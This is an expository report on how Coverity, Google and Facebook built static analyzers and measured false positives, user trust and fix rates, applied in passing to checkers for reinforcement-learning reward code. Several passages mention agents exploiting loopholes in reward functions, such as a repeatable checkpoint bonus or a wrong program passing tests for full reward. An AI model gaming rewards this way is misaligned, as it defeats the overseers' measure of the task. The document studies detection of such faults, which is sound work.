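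The checker in the first row finds faults without knowing what the programmer intended. Using a pointer implies that the programmer believes it is not null, since a null pointer points to no valid memory, but testing it for null afterwards implies that the programmer believes it might be. The analyzer can report the contradiction without deciding which belief is correct. This could help with reward code, which seldom records what its author intended. If one line of the warehouse robot's reward function divided by the energy used and the next line tested whether that energy was zero, a reward checker could report the conflict without a description of the task.

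### How users lose trust

The builders describe a vicious cycle. Users tend to label any report they do not understand as false, even when it is true. These apparent false alarms lower their trust in the tool, which makes them more likely to label other complicated true reports as false. The builders had expected to eliminate false positives through better technology, but this experience changed their minds.

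Some of the wrong labels came from programmers who misunderstood the programming language they were using. In one trial, the analyzer found code that wrote to the fifth element of a four-element array. The programmer insisted, even after a heated argument, that the C standard allows writing one position past the end, which it does not. Another programmer defended using freed memory by saying that the program had not allocated any new memory in between. A third, whose code overwrote a neighboring variable, said that this was intentional.

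Users' labels therefore measure how well people understand the reports as well as how accurate the analyzer is. Suppose that 15 of 100 reports are false, and users also reject 20 of the 85 true ones. The recorded false-positive share is then 35 per cent instead of 15. Coverity's builders do not say whether their 30 per cent danger level and 20 per cent target rest on users' labels or on their own judgment. In this example, the tool exceeds the danger level by users' labels but meets the target if the reports are judged correctly. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* later used code changes as well as labels to study Coverity's reports in five open-source projects.

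Arguing with a confused customer reliably lost the sale, so Coverity's staff tried to get many people into the results meeting. A larger group was more likely to include a respected colleague who understood a reported fault or had suffered from a similar one.

The false-positive share also rises over time if nobody records which reports are false. Reid (2020), in *False positives over time*, summarizes a 2005 paper in which Chou attributed this to developers fixing the real defects and leaving the falsely reported code unchanged. If 20 of 100 reports are false and developers fix 60 of the 80 real defects, the next run yields 40 reports, half of them false. Once they have fixed all 80, only the 20 false reports remain.

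To prevent this, Coverity's product stored the users' labels and applied them again when the same report returned. The research version recognized a report by its error message and its file, function and variable names. It did not use line numbers, because they change whenever somebody inserts a line above. Chou and colleagues note that customers wrote to the support staff when they had to reject the same false alarm twice.

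### The weight of the first reports

People tended to dismiss the tool if the first few reports were false. Its builders suggest that three might be enough, but put a question mark after the number. If false reports were spread randomly, the chance that the first three were all false would be the cube of the share of reports that are false. That chance is 0.8 per cent at a share of 20 per cent, 2.7 per cent at 30 per cent, and 34 per cent at 70 per cent. In 700 trials, about 6 would start with three false reports at a share of 20 per cent, and about 19 at 30 per cent.

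One mistake in the analysis often causes a whole cluster of false reports. Hallem and colleagues give the example of functions that free their argument only under certain conditions. Their analyzer assumed that these functions always freed it, and reported about fifty errors per hundred calls, compared with about one in several hundred calls for ordinary freeing functions.

They used this difference to move the likely true reports to the top of the list. If a program follows a rule *e* times out of *n*, the score of the rule is

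*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

with *p*₀ = 0.5. The score measures how far the program's behavior departs from obeying the rule at random. If the program follows a rule in 199 of 200 cases, *z* is 14, so the single exception is probably a fault. If it follows a rule in 50 of 100 cases, *z* is 0, and the analyzer has probably misunderstood the function. Sorting by this score put all the real errors first.

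A false alarm that looks stupid does more damage than a plausible one. Chou writes that a single one can destroy the tool's credibility. The builders attribute this partly to office politics, because an expensive tool needs an influential supporter inside the company, and that supporter usually has opponents who would enjoy repeating a ridiculous report. Counting false alarms would not reveal this risk, since a ridiculous report and a subtle mistake each count as one.

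Missing an obvious fault can be just as harmful. Coverity lost what Chou and colleagues call a huge sale because its analyzer missed a division by a variable that the program had set to zero a few lines earlier, even though it had found many other faults in the customer's code. Some potential customers also planted faults before a trial and asked why the analyzer had not found them.

### Why deeper analysis could make the product worse

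A developer has to retrace the analyzer's reasoning to confirm a report. If a function frees a pointer and uses it two lines later, this takes seconds. If the reasoning passes through six functions and a dozen conditions, the developer may give up and label the report false. Each additional step is also another place where the analyzer can make a mistake.

Hallem and colleagues had already noticed this when they reported faults to the developers of Linux and OpenBSD. They ranked faults within a single function above those that involved several. Within each group, they sorted reports by the number of lines between the start of the problem and the fault, adding ten lines for every condition between them. A report with 12 lines and one condition scores 22, so it appears before one with 40 lines and three conditions, which scores 70.

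Coverity went further and removed checkers whose reports were too hard to explain. The best-known example is the checker for race conditions, in which two threads access the same data at the same time and the result depends on which is faster. Two threads may both read a counter at 5, add one, and write back 6, so one addition is lost. To confirm such a report, a developer has to follow both threads and check that they can run simultaneously and that no lock protects the counter. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Coverity's builders say the company did without such checkers for many years because the faults were not too difficult to find but were too difficult to explain to many users.

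Detecting concurrency errors may have been a bigger obstacle than they suggest. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2005 that no mainstream language had a completely satisfactory static checker for these errors. Coverity did keep simpler checks, and Engler and colleagues list faults such as acquiring a lock twice or failing to release it. By 2011, Chou again included race conditions among the defects the product could find.

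The analysis that suppressed false alarms had no such limit. When a checker found a possible fault, the product tested whether the program could actually follow the path that led to it. In 2007, the company added a method that translated the conditions along a path into one logical formula and searched for values that satisfied it. If there were none, the path was impossible and the product dropped the report. Internet News covered the announcement in *Coverity Satisfies Code Analysis* (2007). Chou lists four independent methods of this kind. Because they required a lot of computation, they ran only after a checker had found a possible fault.

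Users never had to understand these methods, because a successful one removed a report instead of creating one. The analysis that suppressed reports therefore became far more sophisticated than in the research version, while some of the checkers became simpler. Reports from a reward checker could also be too hard for users to understand. An exploit that takes an agent forty carefully timed actions would be as hard to explain as a race condition.

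### Too many reports to fix

The number of reports affected what customers did with them, even if the reports were true. As a rough rule, companies fixed all the faults if there were fewer than 1,000. Above that, they recorded the existing reports as a baseline, ignored them, and dealt only with new ones. Many companies came up with this practice independently. Chou gives a typical density of one defect per 1,000 lines, so a program of a million lines would reach 1,000 reports on the first run.

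Ignoring known faults in old code can be reasonable, because that code has usually run for years without serious trouble and any change to it may break something. Chou says researchers would have ranked the reports, but customers preferred baselines because new code carries more risk.

This argument is weaker for reward code. A new reward function has no record of successful use, and even an old one may fail when a more capable agent finds a loophole that earlier agents missed.

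Customers also didn't agree that every fault was worth fixing. Some developers accepted that the analyzer had found a crash but didn't care, since a customer would call if it happened. Chou and colleagues think users want the five or ten faults that matter most, and admit that nobody has a good way to identify them. Their open questions include whether static analyzers improve the behavior of software at all. For instance, fixing a fault that always causes a crash could leave behind another that occurs only occasionally and is much harder to track down.

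### The demand for stable results

Customers expected an analyzer to behave like a compiler, which gives the same warnings every time. They wanted the same results after changing their code, and even after installing a new version of the tool. Coverity therefore tried to keep the change in reported faults below 5 per cent per release. This ruled out improvements with unpredictable effects on the reports. The developers also avoided random search, which would have solved several problems with very large programs, and used time limits only as a last resort.

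Small technical changes could have large effects. One version of the analyzer explored the "true" branch of each condition first, and a later version started with the "false" branch. Because the analyzer abandoned a path when it reached a state it had seen before, the order determined which paths it examined in full. The number of reported errors fluctuated by 20 per cent, and customers were furious.

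Some customers gave up accuracy to keep results stable between scans. The product could save what it had learned about each function, and using this in the next scan produced fewer false alarms and found more faults. According to Chou and colleagues, customers commonly turned the feature off because it made the second scan differ from the first. They also said in the talk that the company sacrificed ranking for stability, although Reid reports that Chou had described ranking in 2005 as Coverity's way of dealing with accumulated false alarms.

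An improved analyzer could also look like a failure. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes a company where version 2.4 reported about 2,400 errors and developers fixed about 1,200 of them. After the company upgraded to version 3.6, the total rose to 3,600. The manager was angry that the upgrade had apparently undone his team's work, and that the old version had missed so many errors. Chou and colleagues tell the same story with a total of 2,600 after an upgrade to version 3.5, so the exact numbers are unreliable. In both accounts, however, the total after the upgrade was higher than it had been before the team fixed anything.

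Managers like to show their superiors a falling number of errors, and many companies restricted upgrades for this reason. Some never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade before a release, when additional reports would have been most useful, or before an important meeting. Most large customers upgraded once a year and recorded a new baseline each time.

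## Google: from FindBugs to Tricorder's ten per cent limit

Google tried Coverity's analyzer too, as well as Klocwork, a commercial competitor, and FindBugs, a free analyzer for Java. All three largely fell out of use. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (*Tricorder*, 2015) blame false positives, trouble with the size of Google's codebase, and a poor fit with the way developers worked. They built Tricorder, a platform that runs many small analyzers on each code change and shows the reports as comments in the code review. It went into production in July 2013. Google's managers typically do not require engineers to use static analysis, so Tricorder depended on engineers wanting its reports, and its builders set a numerical limit on unwelcome ones.

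### Three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs searches compiled Java programs for patterns that usually indicate a mistake, such as a function that calls itself forever. William Pugh of the University of Maryland created it with David Hovemeyer. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how a small team called BugBot worked with Pugh on three attempts to introduce FindBugs at Google.

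In Google's first attempt, which began in 2006, FindBugs analyzed the entire Java codebase every night, and engineers could look up the warnings on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. Using it meant interrupting their usual work and separating new warnings from old ones.

The BugBot team then read the new warnings and filed bug reports for the most important ones. Developers no longer had to sort the warnings, but a small team could not keep this up for a codebase of Google's size.

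In the third attempt, FindBugs ran whenever a developer sent a change for review and posted its warnings as review comments, where Tricorder's reports would later appear. The comments sometimes arrived late or presented old problems as new. Developers could hide warnings or filter them by FindBugs's confidence, so two people looking at the same change might see different comments. A developer who had cleaned up one kind of warning could find teammates still adding new cases of it. Google ended the experiment in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. In 2014, only 35 developers ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

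Moving reports into code review was therefore not enough to make developers act on them. With Tricorder, Google also restricted most comments to changed lines, abolished personal filters and removed analyzers that annoyed people. It introduced these measures together, so we cannot tell from its record how much each contributed.

### Correct warnings that nobody fixed

In May 2009, during the second attempt, hundreds of Google engineers took part in a "Fixit" week devoted to FindBugs warnings.

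| | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs produced | 9,473 | |
| Engineers reviewed | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Engineers fixed | 640 | 16% |

Engineers filed almost three bug reports for every warning they fixed. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* concludes that many of the warnings pointed to actual bugs, but a significant fraction were not important enough to fix.

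Google calls a report an effective false positive if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. A correct report therefore counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it or doesn't care about the fault, while an incorrect report doesn't count if the developer changes the code anyway. For example, one of Google's analyzers flags calls to the `contains` method of Java's hash tables, which searches the stored values although programmers often expect it to search the keys. The report is incorrect if the programmer did want to search the values, but the programmer may still switch to the clearer name `containsValue`, in which case Google counts the report as a success.

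FindBugs's rate of effective false positives in the Fixit depends on what counts as positive action. Sadowski and colleagues count only action to resolve the warning, which makes 84 per cent of the reviewed warnings effective false positives. If filing a bug report is enough, the share is at most 56 per cent.

The definition gives analyzer writers a reason to improve their explanations. Google once introduced a check for a Java function that inserts values into a string but accepts only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, a developer complained that the check had miscounted the placeholders. The check was right every time, because the developer had used a placeholder that the function does not accept. The complaints stopped after the team explained in the message that the function accepts only `%s`. For another analyzer, misread messages accounted for 75 per cent of the complaints made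 through Tricorder.

The drawback is that a developer's mistake counts against the analyzer, as with the labels from Coverity's users. Suppose the author of the warehouse robot's reward function dismisses the report about the repeatable bonus because they wrongly believe that the simulator ends the episode at the checkpoint. The most valuable of the five reports then counts as an effective false positive. A company can use the share of effective false positives to tell when developers are about to abandon a tool, but it is a poor measure of how many real faults the tool finds.

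### Stricter limits for reports that interrupt more

Google allows more effective false positives in places where they disrupt less work.

| Where the report appears | Effective false positives allowed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error, which stops the build | Essentially none | Concerns correctness, not style; easy to fix; little delay to compiling |
| Comment in code review | Up to 10% | Usually on changed lines only; ready within minutes |
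| Optional display in code search | No published limit | A specialized team reads the results |

A false compiler error would prevent a developer from building correct code, so a compiler check has to be narrow. The first one Google added to its Java compiler catches a mistake in calls to `checkNotNull`, which takes a value and an error message and stops the program if the value is null. Programmers sometimes swap the two arguments, so the function tests the message, which is never null. The check looks for fixed text where the value should be, and the repair is to swap the arguments back.

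Before turning on such a check, the engineers who wrote it run it over the whole codebase and fix every existing case, because the new error would otherwise break builds that had been working. A program divides the fixes into small patches, and the teams that own the code approve them. In a survey of developers who had received these patches, 57 per cent were happy with them, 41 per cent were neutral and 2 per cent objected.

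Google's Java and C++ compilers show no warnings. In a book chapter on static analysis, Google explains that its developers repeatedly ignored the warnings, so it either makes a check stop the build, moves it to code review or removes it.

Authors expect imperfect feedback in a code review and weigh each comment before acting. The reviewer also sees the analyzer's comments, which puts some pressure on the author to deal with them. Reviews of changes longer than one line take over an hour on average, so an analyzer can run for several minutes without delaying anyone.

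Google runs noisier analyses overnight and shows the results in its code search tool to people who switch them on. Most developers never do, as the display is for clean-up teams and for security and privacy specialists, who examine a problem across the whole codebase. Google notes that people may tolerate far more false positives from security analyses that identify critical problems, as Coverity's founders also found.

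The effective share also varies between projects. One analyzer warns that a change to a data format will make older data unreadable, which is useful to teams that store such data but a nuisance to others. Google therefore made it optional. By January 2018 there were about 70 optional analyses, and 2,500 projects had switched on at least one. Individual developers cannot change the selection. When Tricorder's team removed personal filters, developers complained immediately, and the team learned from some of the complaints that a C++ style checker was also running on Objective-C files. Developers had been hiding its comments instead of reporting the error.

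### Reports at compile time and after check-in

The engineers who build Google's analysis tools argue that developers value a report more if they get it early. Google logs every build, so the engineers could identify and survey people who had recently seen a particular compiler error. They also surveyed people who had received a patch for the same kind of problem in code already checked in to the shared codebase. Respondents judged 74 per cent of the issues found at compile time to be "real problems", compared with 21 per cent of those in checked-in code. They called 6 per cent of the compile-time issues critical, and none of the others. The article does not give the number of respondents.

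The two groups judged different pieces of code, which makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of selection. Checked-in code has been through testing and review, and often through months of use. Faults that cause visible trouble tend to be gone by then, so those that remain really are less serious on average. The article gives this explanation and calls it the survivor effect. The situations also differed, since one group had a build that would not run and the other had working code that somebody proposed to change. Sadowski and colleagues report a smaller gap from an earlier survey of the same kind, in which developers were twice as likely to consider an error a significant bug if they met it as a compiler error.

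The survivor effect depends on people noticing faults. A reward function that repeatedly gives the checkpoint bonus runs without any error message, so people would be less likely to find and fix this fault, even after months of use.

### How a new check gets into Tricorder

Sadowski and colleagues list four criteria for a new check.

1. The warning is easy to understand, and it is clear how to fix the problem. This rules out scores for how complicated a function is, since a high score does not tell the developer what to change.
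2. There are very few false positives. Developers should feel that the check points out an actual issue at least 90 per cent of the time.
3. The problem could have a significant impact. Experts in the programming language decide whether it does.
4. The warning appears with a small but noticeable frequency. One that appears everywhere is probably not causing any real harm.

To test the second criterion, Tricorder's team runs the check on existing code and inspects a sample of the reports by hand. The paper specifies a statistically sound sample but gives no size. A sample of 100 reports would leave much doubt, because if 10 were false, the true share of false reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent.

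The inspection measures something different from the effective share, because members of the tool team judge the reports outside a code review. A check can pass the inspection and still annoy developers later, so some people who write checks try them out on volunteers first.

The criteria favor simple checks. Unlike Astrée, the analyzers that the 2015 paper describes do not follow values through a program, and Google states that almost all of its analyzers look at one function at a time. One successful check finds code that shifts a 32-bit number by 32 places, which has no effect in Java, and Google fixed 31 cases. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* gives four reasons for leaving out deeper analyses. They would need a large investment in infrastructure and a lot of work to reduce false positives, it is hard even to find out whether a complicated check is worthwhile, and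 Google still had plenty of simple analyzers to add. Google also concedes in the article that many serious problems do not meet the standard for compiler errors. It kept its effective false-positive rate low partly by choosing faults that are easy to recognize, and neither paper estimates how many other faults its analyzers miss.

### The not-useful rate

Each of Tricorder's comments has buttons. The author of the change or a reviewer can click NOT USEFUL, which offers to file a complaint with the team that owns the analyzer. A reviewer can click PLEASE FIX to ask the author to deal with the problem. If the analyzer suggests a repair, the author can accept it with APPLY FIX. Tricorder's team computes a rate for every analyzer from these clicks:

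not-useful rate = NOT USEFUL / (NOT USEFUL + PLEASE FIX + APPLY FIX)

In January 2018, developers clicked NOT USEFUL about 250 times a day, PLEASE FIX about 5,000 times and APPLY FIX about 3,000 times. NOT USEFUL therefore made up 250 / 8,250, or 3 per cent, of clicks across the platform. Google's chapter gives similar click counts but puts the overall effective false-positive rate at "just below 5%", without showing the calculation. It may leave out the APPLY FIX clicks, which would give 250 / 5,250, or 4.8 per cent. Including them may count one report as two successes, because a reviewer can ask for a fix and the author can then apply it.

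The larger problem is that the formula ignores every report that nobody clicks on. In 2015, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day. Developers clicked PLEASE FIX on 716 of them and NOT USEFUL on 48, together less than 1 per cent. Most of the findings concerned unchanged lines and never appeared in the review. Google could not measure how many of the remaining findings developers looked at.

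Suppose that developers saw 10,000 of the 93,000 findings. They clicked on 764 and did not click on the other 9,236. If they fixed all 9,236 anyway, only 48 of the 10,000 findings were effective false positives, or 0.5 per cent. If they ignored all 9,236, the share was 93 per cent. The not-useful rate is the same in both cases, about 6 per cent before counting applied fixes.

Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure. Many developers fix a problem before the reviewer sees it, or make the fix in their own editor, and neither produces a click, so the rate is too high. Others ignore a comment they dislike without clicking NOT USEFUL, which makes the rate too low. Some click the button by accident. They still consider the rate a good signal of "developer annoyance", which is a more modest claim than saying it measures effective false positives.

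The platform's average is also a poor measure of bug-finding, because style checks accounted for about 79,000 of the 93,000 daily findings and 416 of the 716 PLEASE FIX clicks. Error Prone, which looks for bugs in Java code, produced about 80 findings a day. Its rate was also low, but it varied more from week to week because Error Prone received fewer clicks.

Changes in the code itself are better evidence than button clicks that Tricorder improved it. The team counted weekly occurrences of a certain redundant expression in Google's C++ code. The number fell sharply once Tricorder began to comment on the expression, including in code that nobody had sent for review because of the check. For problems that were more complicated to repair, the number sometimes only stopped rising.

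### From probation to removal

In 2015, Tricorder's team put an analyzer on probation when its not-useful rate reached 10 per cent, and its author had to show progress. Above 25 per cent, the team might switch it off immediately. By 2018 the published rule was stricter, and the team disabled any analyzer above 10 per cent until its authors had improved it.

Google's practice may have changed less than its rule. Both papers describe a team that prefers to work with an analyzer's authors. In 2015 the team was less concerned about a temporary rise in an analyzer's false-alarm rate if few developers saw its results, and by 2018 it had rarely disabled an analyzer permanently. Google's chapter gives no percentage and says only that the team disables analyzers whose authors do not work on the problem.

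The 2018 article also describes the measure as a ratio between PLEASE FIX and NOT USEFUL clicks, without mentioning APPLY FIX. Leaving out APPLY FIX clicks can put an analyzer over the ten per cent limit. With 10 NOT USEFUL, 80 PLEASE FIX and 40 APPLY FIX clicks, the rate is 7.7 per cent by the 2015 formula and 11.1 per cent without them.

For example, a checker of comments in Java code started 2014 on probation, and its developer brought the rate below 10 per cent. In week 24 a bug made it produce bad reports, and NOT USEFUL clicks rose steeply. The developer found the bug from the click records and the attached complaints, and released a fix in week 33.

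A rule like this is reliable only with a lot of clicks. Suppose that, over the long run, 5 per cent of the clicks on an analyzer's results are NOT USEFUL, and that it receives 20 clicks a week. In about one week out of four, it will get two or more NOT USEFUL clicks by chance alone, which puts it at 10 per cent or higher. Google has tens of thousands of developers to supply the clicks. A single research group using a reward checker would have to collect them for months before the rate was reliable.

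None of Google's accounts describes an experiment behind the figure of 10 per cent. Sadowski and colleagues write that it matches the threshold at other companies "such as Coverity", and cite Coverity's 2012 report on its scans of open-source code. However, Coverity's builders named 20 per cent as their target in a 2010 article. The company may have tightened its target in between, or the two figures may refer to different things. According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the first author initially chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. Developers kept using Tricorder with this limit, but Google never reports trying a different one on comparable teams, so we can't tell whether they would have left at 15 per cent.

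### The same buttons for mutants and language models

Google has since put other kinds of automated comment into its code reviews, with similar buttons. One kind comes from mutation testing, which checks a program's tests by planting small faults, called mutants, in the program. If all the tests still pass, they would have missed that fault, and a comment suggests adding a test. (Where a test suite serves as reward code, a surviving mutant is often a wrong program that would earn full reward.)

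*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google raised the share of reported mutants that developers judged productive from 15 to 89 per cent over six years. A typical unproductive mutant changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16, which affects memory use but not results, so a test for it would be pointless. Whenever complaints revealed a whole class of useless mutants, the team wrote a rule to stop producing it. There are now more than a hundred such rules, and the team accepts that they also suppress some useful mutants. The 11 per cent of mutants that are still unproductive would be just above Tricorder's ten per cent limit, if the two measures are comparable. The team also reports at most seven mutants per file in a change on average, because it fears that developers would otherwise stop reading them.

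Since May 2025, a tool called Auto-Diagnose has used Google's Gemini model to explain why an integration test, which runs several components together, has failed. The model reads the log files and posts a probable cause in the code review. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rated the tool "Not helpful" in 5.8 per cent of cases, and that it ranked 14th for helpfulness among 370 tools that post in code review. In an earlier trial, three experts accepted 64 of 71 diagnoses, and the other seven failed because log files were missing. Auto-Diagnose has an easier task than a static analyzer because it runs only after a test has failed, whereas an analyzer must first decide whether anything is wrong.

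AutoCommenter is a language model that Google trained on its reviewers' past comments to find violations of its coding guidelines. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) measure its useful ratio, the share of positive clicks among comments that received any click. During a trial with about 3,000 volunteers, the ratio stayed at 54 per cent. The team wanted 80 per cent before giving the tool to more people, which would still allow 20 per cent negative feedback, twice Tricorder's limit.

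To find out what was wrong, the team had 15 developers from other teams rate about 370 of the comments without seeing the original feedback. They judged 60 per cent useful. Many of the bad comments concerned a few guidelines that were vague, disputed or too trivial to enforce, such as using full stops in code comments. Suppressing 17 guidelines would have raised the developers' ratio from 54 to 66 per cent. The team suppressed five more and rewrote the explanations for those that came up often, which brought the ratio to 80 per cent. AutoCommenter went to about half of Google's developers in July 2023 and to the rest in October.

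Vijayvergiya and colleagues later estimated what happened to comments that nobody clicked, which the 2015 paper could not do. Only about 10 per cent of AutoCommenter's code review comments receive a click, a rate they describe as comparable to that of Google's other analyzers. They compared 6,000 pairs of code versions, one from when the comment appeared and one from when the author finished the change. In half of the pairs, the model no longer made the comment on the finished version. They inspected 40 of these by hand and found that the author had resolved the issue in 80 per cent. Multiplying the two proportions gives an estimated resolution rate of 40 per cent.

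About 20 per cent of AutoCommenter's comments are unwelcome if judged by clicks, but nearer 60 per cent are effective false positives by Google's own definition. The estimate comes from a small sample, but no plausible error in it would account for the difference. An analyzer that meets Tricorder's 10 per cent limit could likewise have a much higher share of effective false positives. Even a resolved comment does not prove that the fault was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply a suggested edit or close the discussion while the problem remains.

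## Facebook: Infer and Zoncolan in code review

Facebook's analyzer Infer looks for faults such as null pointers and memory leaks, mainly in the company's phone apps. At first it ran once a night on the whole Android codebase. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the issues. When the team had Infer comment on code changes during review instead, the fix rate rose to over 70 per cent. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), an article by engineers who built the company's analyzers, describes both attempts. O'Hearn (2023), in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, dates the episode to 2014 and stresses that the analysis was the same both times.

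The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who offered two explanations. The first was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives a report about unrelated code has to put the current problem aside and work out what the other code does, whereas a developer whose change is under review is already thinking about that code. The second was relevance. The person who caused a fault in old code may have left the company or moved on to different work, but a comment on a change usually reaches the person who has just introduced the fault.

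### What else differed between the two attempts

The problem with this comparison is that more than the timing changed, not that the number of issues was small. If developers had been fixing 70 per cent of reports, the chance that they would fix no more than two out of 20 would be less than one in twenty million.

The nightly list covered code of any age, while the review comments covered only newly introduced faults, so the survivor effect that Google describes may have made the nightly issues less serious. Fixing old code also meant starting a new change, with its own tests and review, instead of editing one that was still open. The team had to guess who should get a nightly issue, but a review comment went to the author of the change, and the reviewers could also see it.

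The article doesn't describe a randomized test that isolates the effect of timing. Facebook could have run one by showing a random half of the new reports as review comments and sending the other half to the same authors a day later.

The article states that the false-positive rate was the same in both attempts, but the two sets of reports came from different code. The nightly list may have contained a larger share of false reports, because these accumulate in old code, as Chou observed at Coverity. The article doesn't explain how the team reached its estimate of less than 20 per cent.

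*Moving Fast with Software Verification*, an earlier account by Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, is more cautious. It says only that lists from whole-program runs were "less effective", and gives context switching as one reason among others. Google had also shown FindBugs warnings in code review without lasting success. The Facebook record therefore supports the claim that a low false-positive share is not enough more strongly than the claim that reporting during review is enough. Infer still runs in batch mode to track existing issues and for occasional clean-up campaigns, but most of the 100,000 issues that developers resolved between 2014 and 2019 came from review comments.

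### How Infer analyzes a change in minutes

A comment is useful only if it arrives during the review. Facebook wanted Infer to report within about ten minutes in 2015, and within 15 to 20 minutes by 2019, including the time to fetch and build the code. Analyzing the complete Android and iPhone code took over four hours in 2015, according to Calcagno and colleagues.

Infer saves time by summarizing each procedure. The summary states what must be in memory when the procedure starts and what will be there when it ends. Infer works out both from the code, without examining the procedure's callers. The following example is adapted from O'Hearn's talk.

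```c
node *p(node *y) {
    node *x = new_node();    /* a list with one element */
    node *z = new_node();    /* another such list */
    foo(x, y);
    foo(x, z);
    return x;
}
```

Suppose Infer has already summarized `foo` as needing two separate lists and leaving a single list that starts at its first argument. Infer then goes through the two calls in `p`.

| Call | Lists known to exist | Lists that `foo` needs | Missing | Not used by the call |
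|---|---|---|---|---|
| `foo(x, y)` | x, z | x, y | y | z |
| `foo(x, z)` | x, z | x, z | none | none |

Nothing in `p` creates the list `y`, so Infer makes it a requirement on the caller. The summary of `p` is that it needs a list `y` and returns a list. The technique is called bi-abduction, because it solves for two unknowns at once in

*H* ∗ *A* ⊢ *H*′ ∗ *F*

where *H* describes the known memory and *H*′ the memory that the called procedure needs. Infer looks for the missing part *A* and the unused part *F*. The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate areas of memory, and ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. Since the areas are separate, the first call cannot affect `z`, and Infer can carry that fact over without checking it again.

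Infer stores the summaries. When a developer edits `p`, Infer reanalyzes `p` and the procedures that depend on it, and looks up the stored summaries for `foo` and everything else. In 2015, a nightly run over all the code kept the stored summaries current.

To report only new issues, Infer analyzes the code with and without the change and compares the results. Like Coverity's analyzer, it recognizes an old issue by its error message instead of its line number. Renaming a class or field can still make an old issue look new, according to *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018).

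Summaries also let Infer find faults that span several procedures. In the encryption library OpenSSL, it found a null pointer that originated several calls away from the line that used it, and the explanation had 61 steps. In 2017, Facebook's engineers looked at the null-pointer faults, data races and security faults that developers had fixed. In each category, more than half involved several procedures. Analyzers that examine one function at a time, as almost all of Google's do, would have missed these faults. Coverity had withdrawn some checkers because users could not follow long explanations. Facebook's developers evidently followed many long explanations, perhaps because they had just written part of the code and had a tool for stepping through each explanation.

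### RacerD: from proving safety to finding races

In early 2016, members of the Infer team began working on a tool to prove that a program contains no data races, such as two threads updating the same counter at once. They expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Later that year, Facebook's Android engineers asked for help converting part of the News Feed from one thread to several. The conversion affected hundreds of classes written without multiple threads in mind, and it could not wait for the proof tool.

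The team changed its aim and built RacerD, which reports likely races quickly but may miss some. RacerD summarizes how each method accesses data, then compares the summaries in pairs. Blackshear and colleagues illustrate this with a class in which several methods use the same counter.

| Method | Known to run on the main thread | Holds a lock | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Write |
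| B | Yes | No | Read |
| C | No | Yes | Read |
| D | No | Yes | Write |
| E | No | No | Read |

Two accesses are safe if both only read, both run on the main thread, or both hold a lock. Methods A, B and C are therefore safe together. Adding D creates a race with B, which reads the counter without a lock. Adding E creates races with A and D. RacerD finds these conflicts without trying the possible orders of instructions. Two threads of 40 instructions each can interleave in so many ways that checking them all, at a billion per second, would take more than three million years.

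The simplifications that make RacerD this fast also make it miss some races. It treats all locks as one, so it misses a race between two methods that hold different locks. It also compares only accesses written in the same way, so it can miss a race if two variables with different names refer to the same object. Facebook's engineers tried two additional analyses that would have found more races, but both raised too many false alarms to go into production.

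Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) wanted to know why a tool with so many shortcuts gave such accurate reports. In *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, they proved that RacerDX, a modified version of the tool, reports only true races under certain assumptions. Users can therefore trust its reports when those assumptions hold, whereas soundness in Astrée's sense allows them to trust a clean result.

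The theorem's most important assumption is that a program may take either branch of every "if", regardless of the condition. If a method takes a lock only when a second thread is running, RacerDX reports the unlocked access as a race. The report is true in the theorem's model, where the program may skip the lock at any time, but false for the real program. Facebook's Android engineers had told the team that most of their product code used locks in a simpler way, so the assumption usually held. The theorem also excludes recursion, because a function that calls itself forever would make any later access unreachable, and a report about that access would be false.

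The theorem does not hold for RacerD itself. On a set of Java projects, RacerDX made 10 to 57 per cent fewer reports than RacerD. Gorogiannis and colleagues argue that RacerDX would still have found thousands of races at Facebook, where developers had resolved about 2,500 of RacerD's reports. If fixes fell in proportion to reports, RacerDX would have led to between 1,100 and 2,250 fixes, so "thousands" is right only towards the top of the range. RacerD's developers did begin to use the theorem as a guide when deciding which shortcuts to allow.

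### Why half of RacerD's reports went unfixed

The period covered by the 2,500 fixes is unclear. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* assigns them to the year up to March 2018, while Blackshear and colleagues write "over a year" in one place and "the past 6 months" in another. Some of the fixes changed the program to avoid a race, but others only added annotations recording an assumption about threads, such as that a method runs only on the main thread. Such an annotation can remove a report without changing what the program does.

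Developers fixed about 50 per cent of RacerD's reports before committing the change. Blackshear and colleagues point out that some of the rest were also correct. A developer may postpone the fix to a later change, or the cause may lie in another team's code. The same problem would arise with a reward checker. The warehouse robot's repeatable bonus appears as a fault in the reward function, but the best fix may be to end the episode in the simulator, which somebody else may maintain.

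To estimate how many of RacerD's reports were false, Blackshear and colleagues used another Infer check, which finds values that a program stores but never uses. In theory that check makes no mistakes, yet developers fixed only 70 per cent of its reports. They concluded that about 30 per cent of reports go unfixed for reasons other than being false. Subtracting this from the 50 per cent of RacerD's reports that went unfixed leaves a false-positive share of about 20 per cent.

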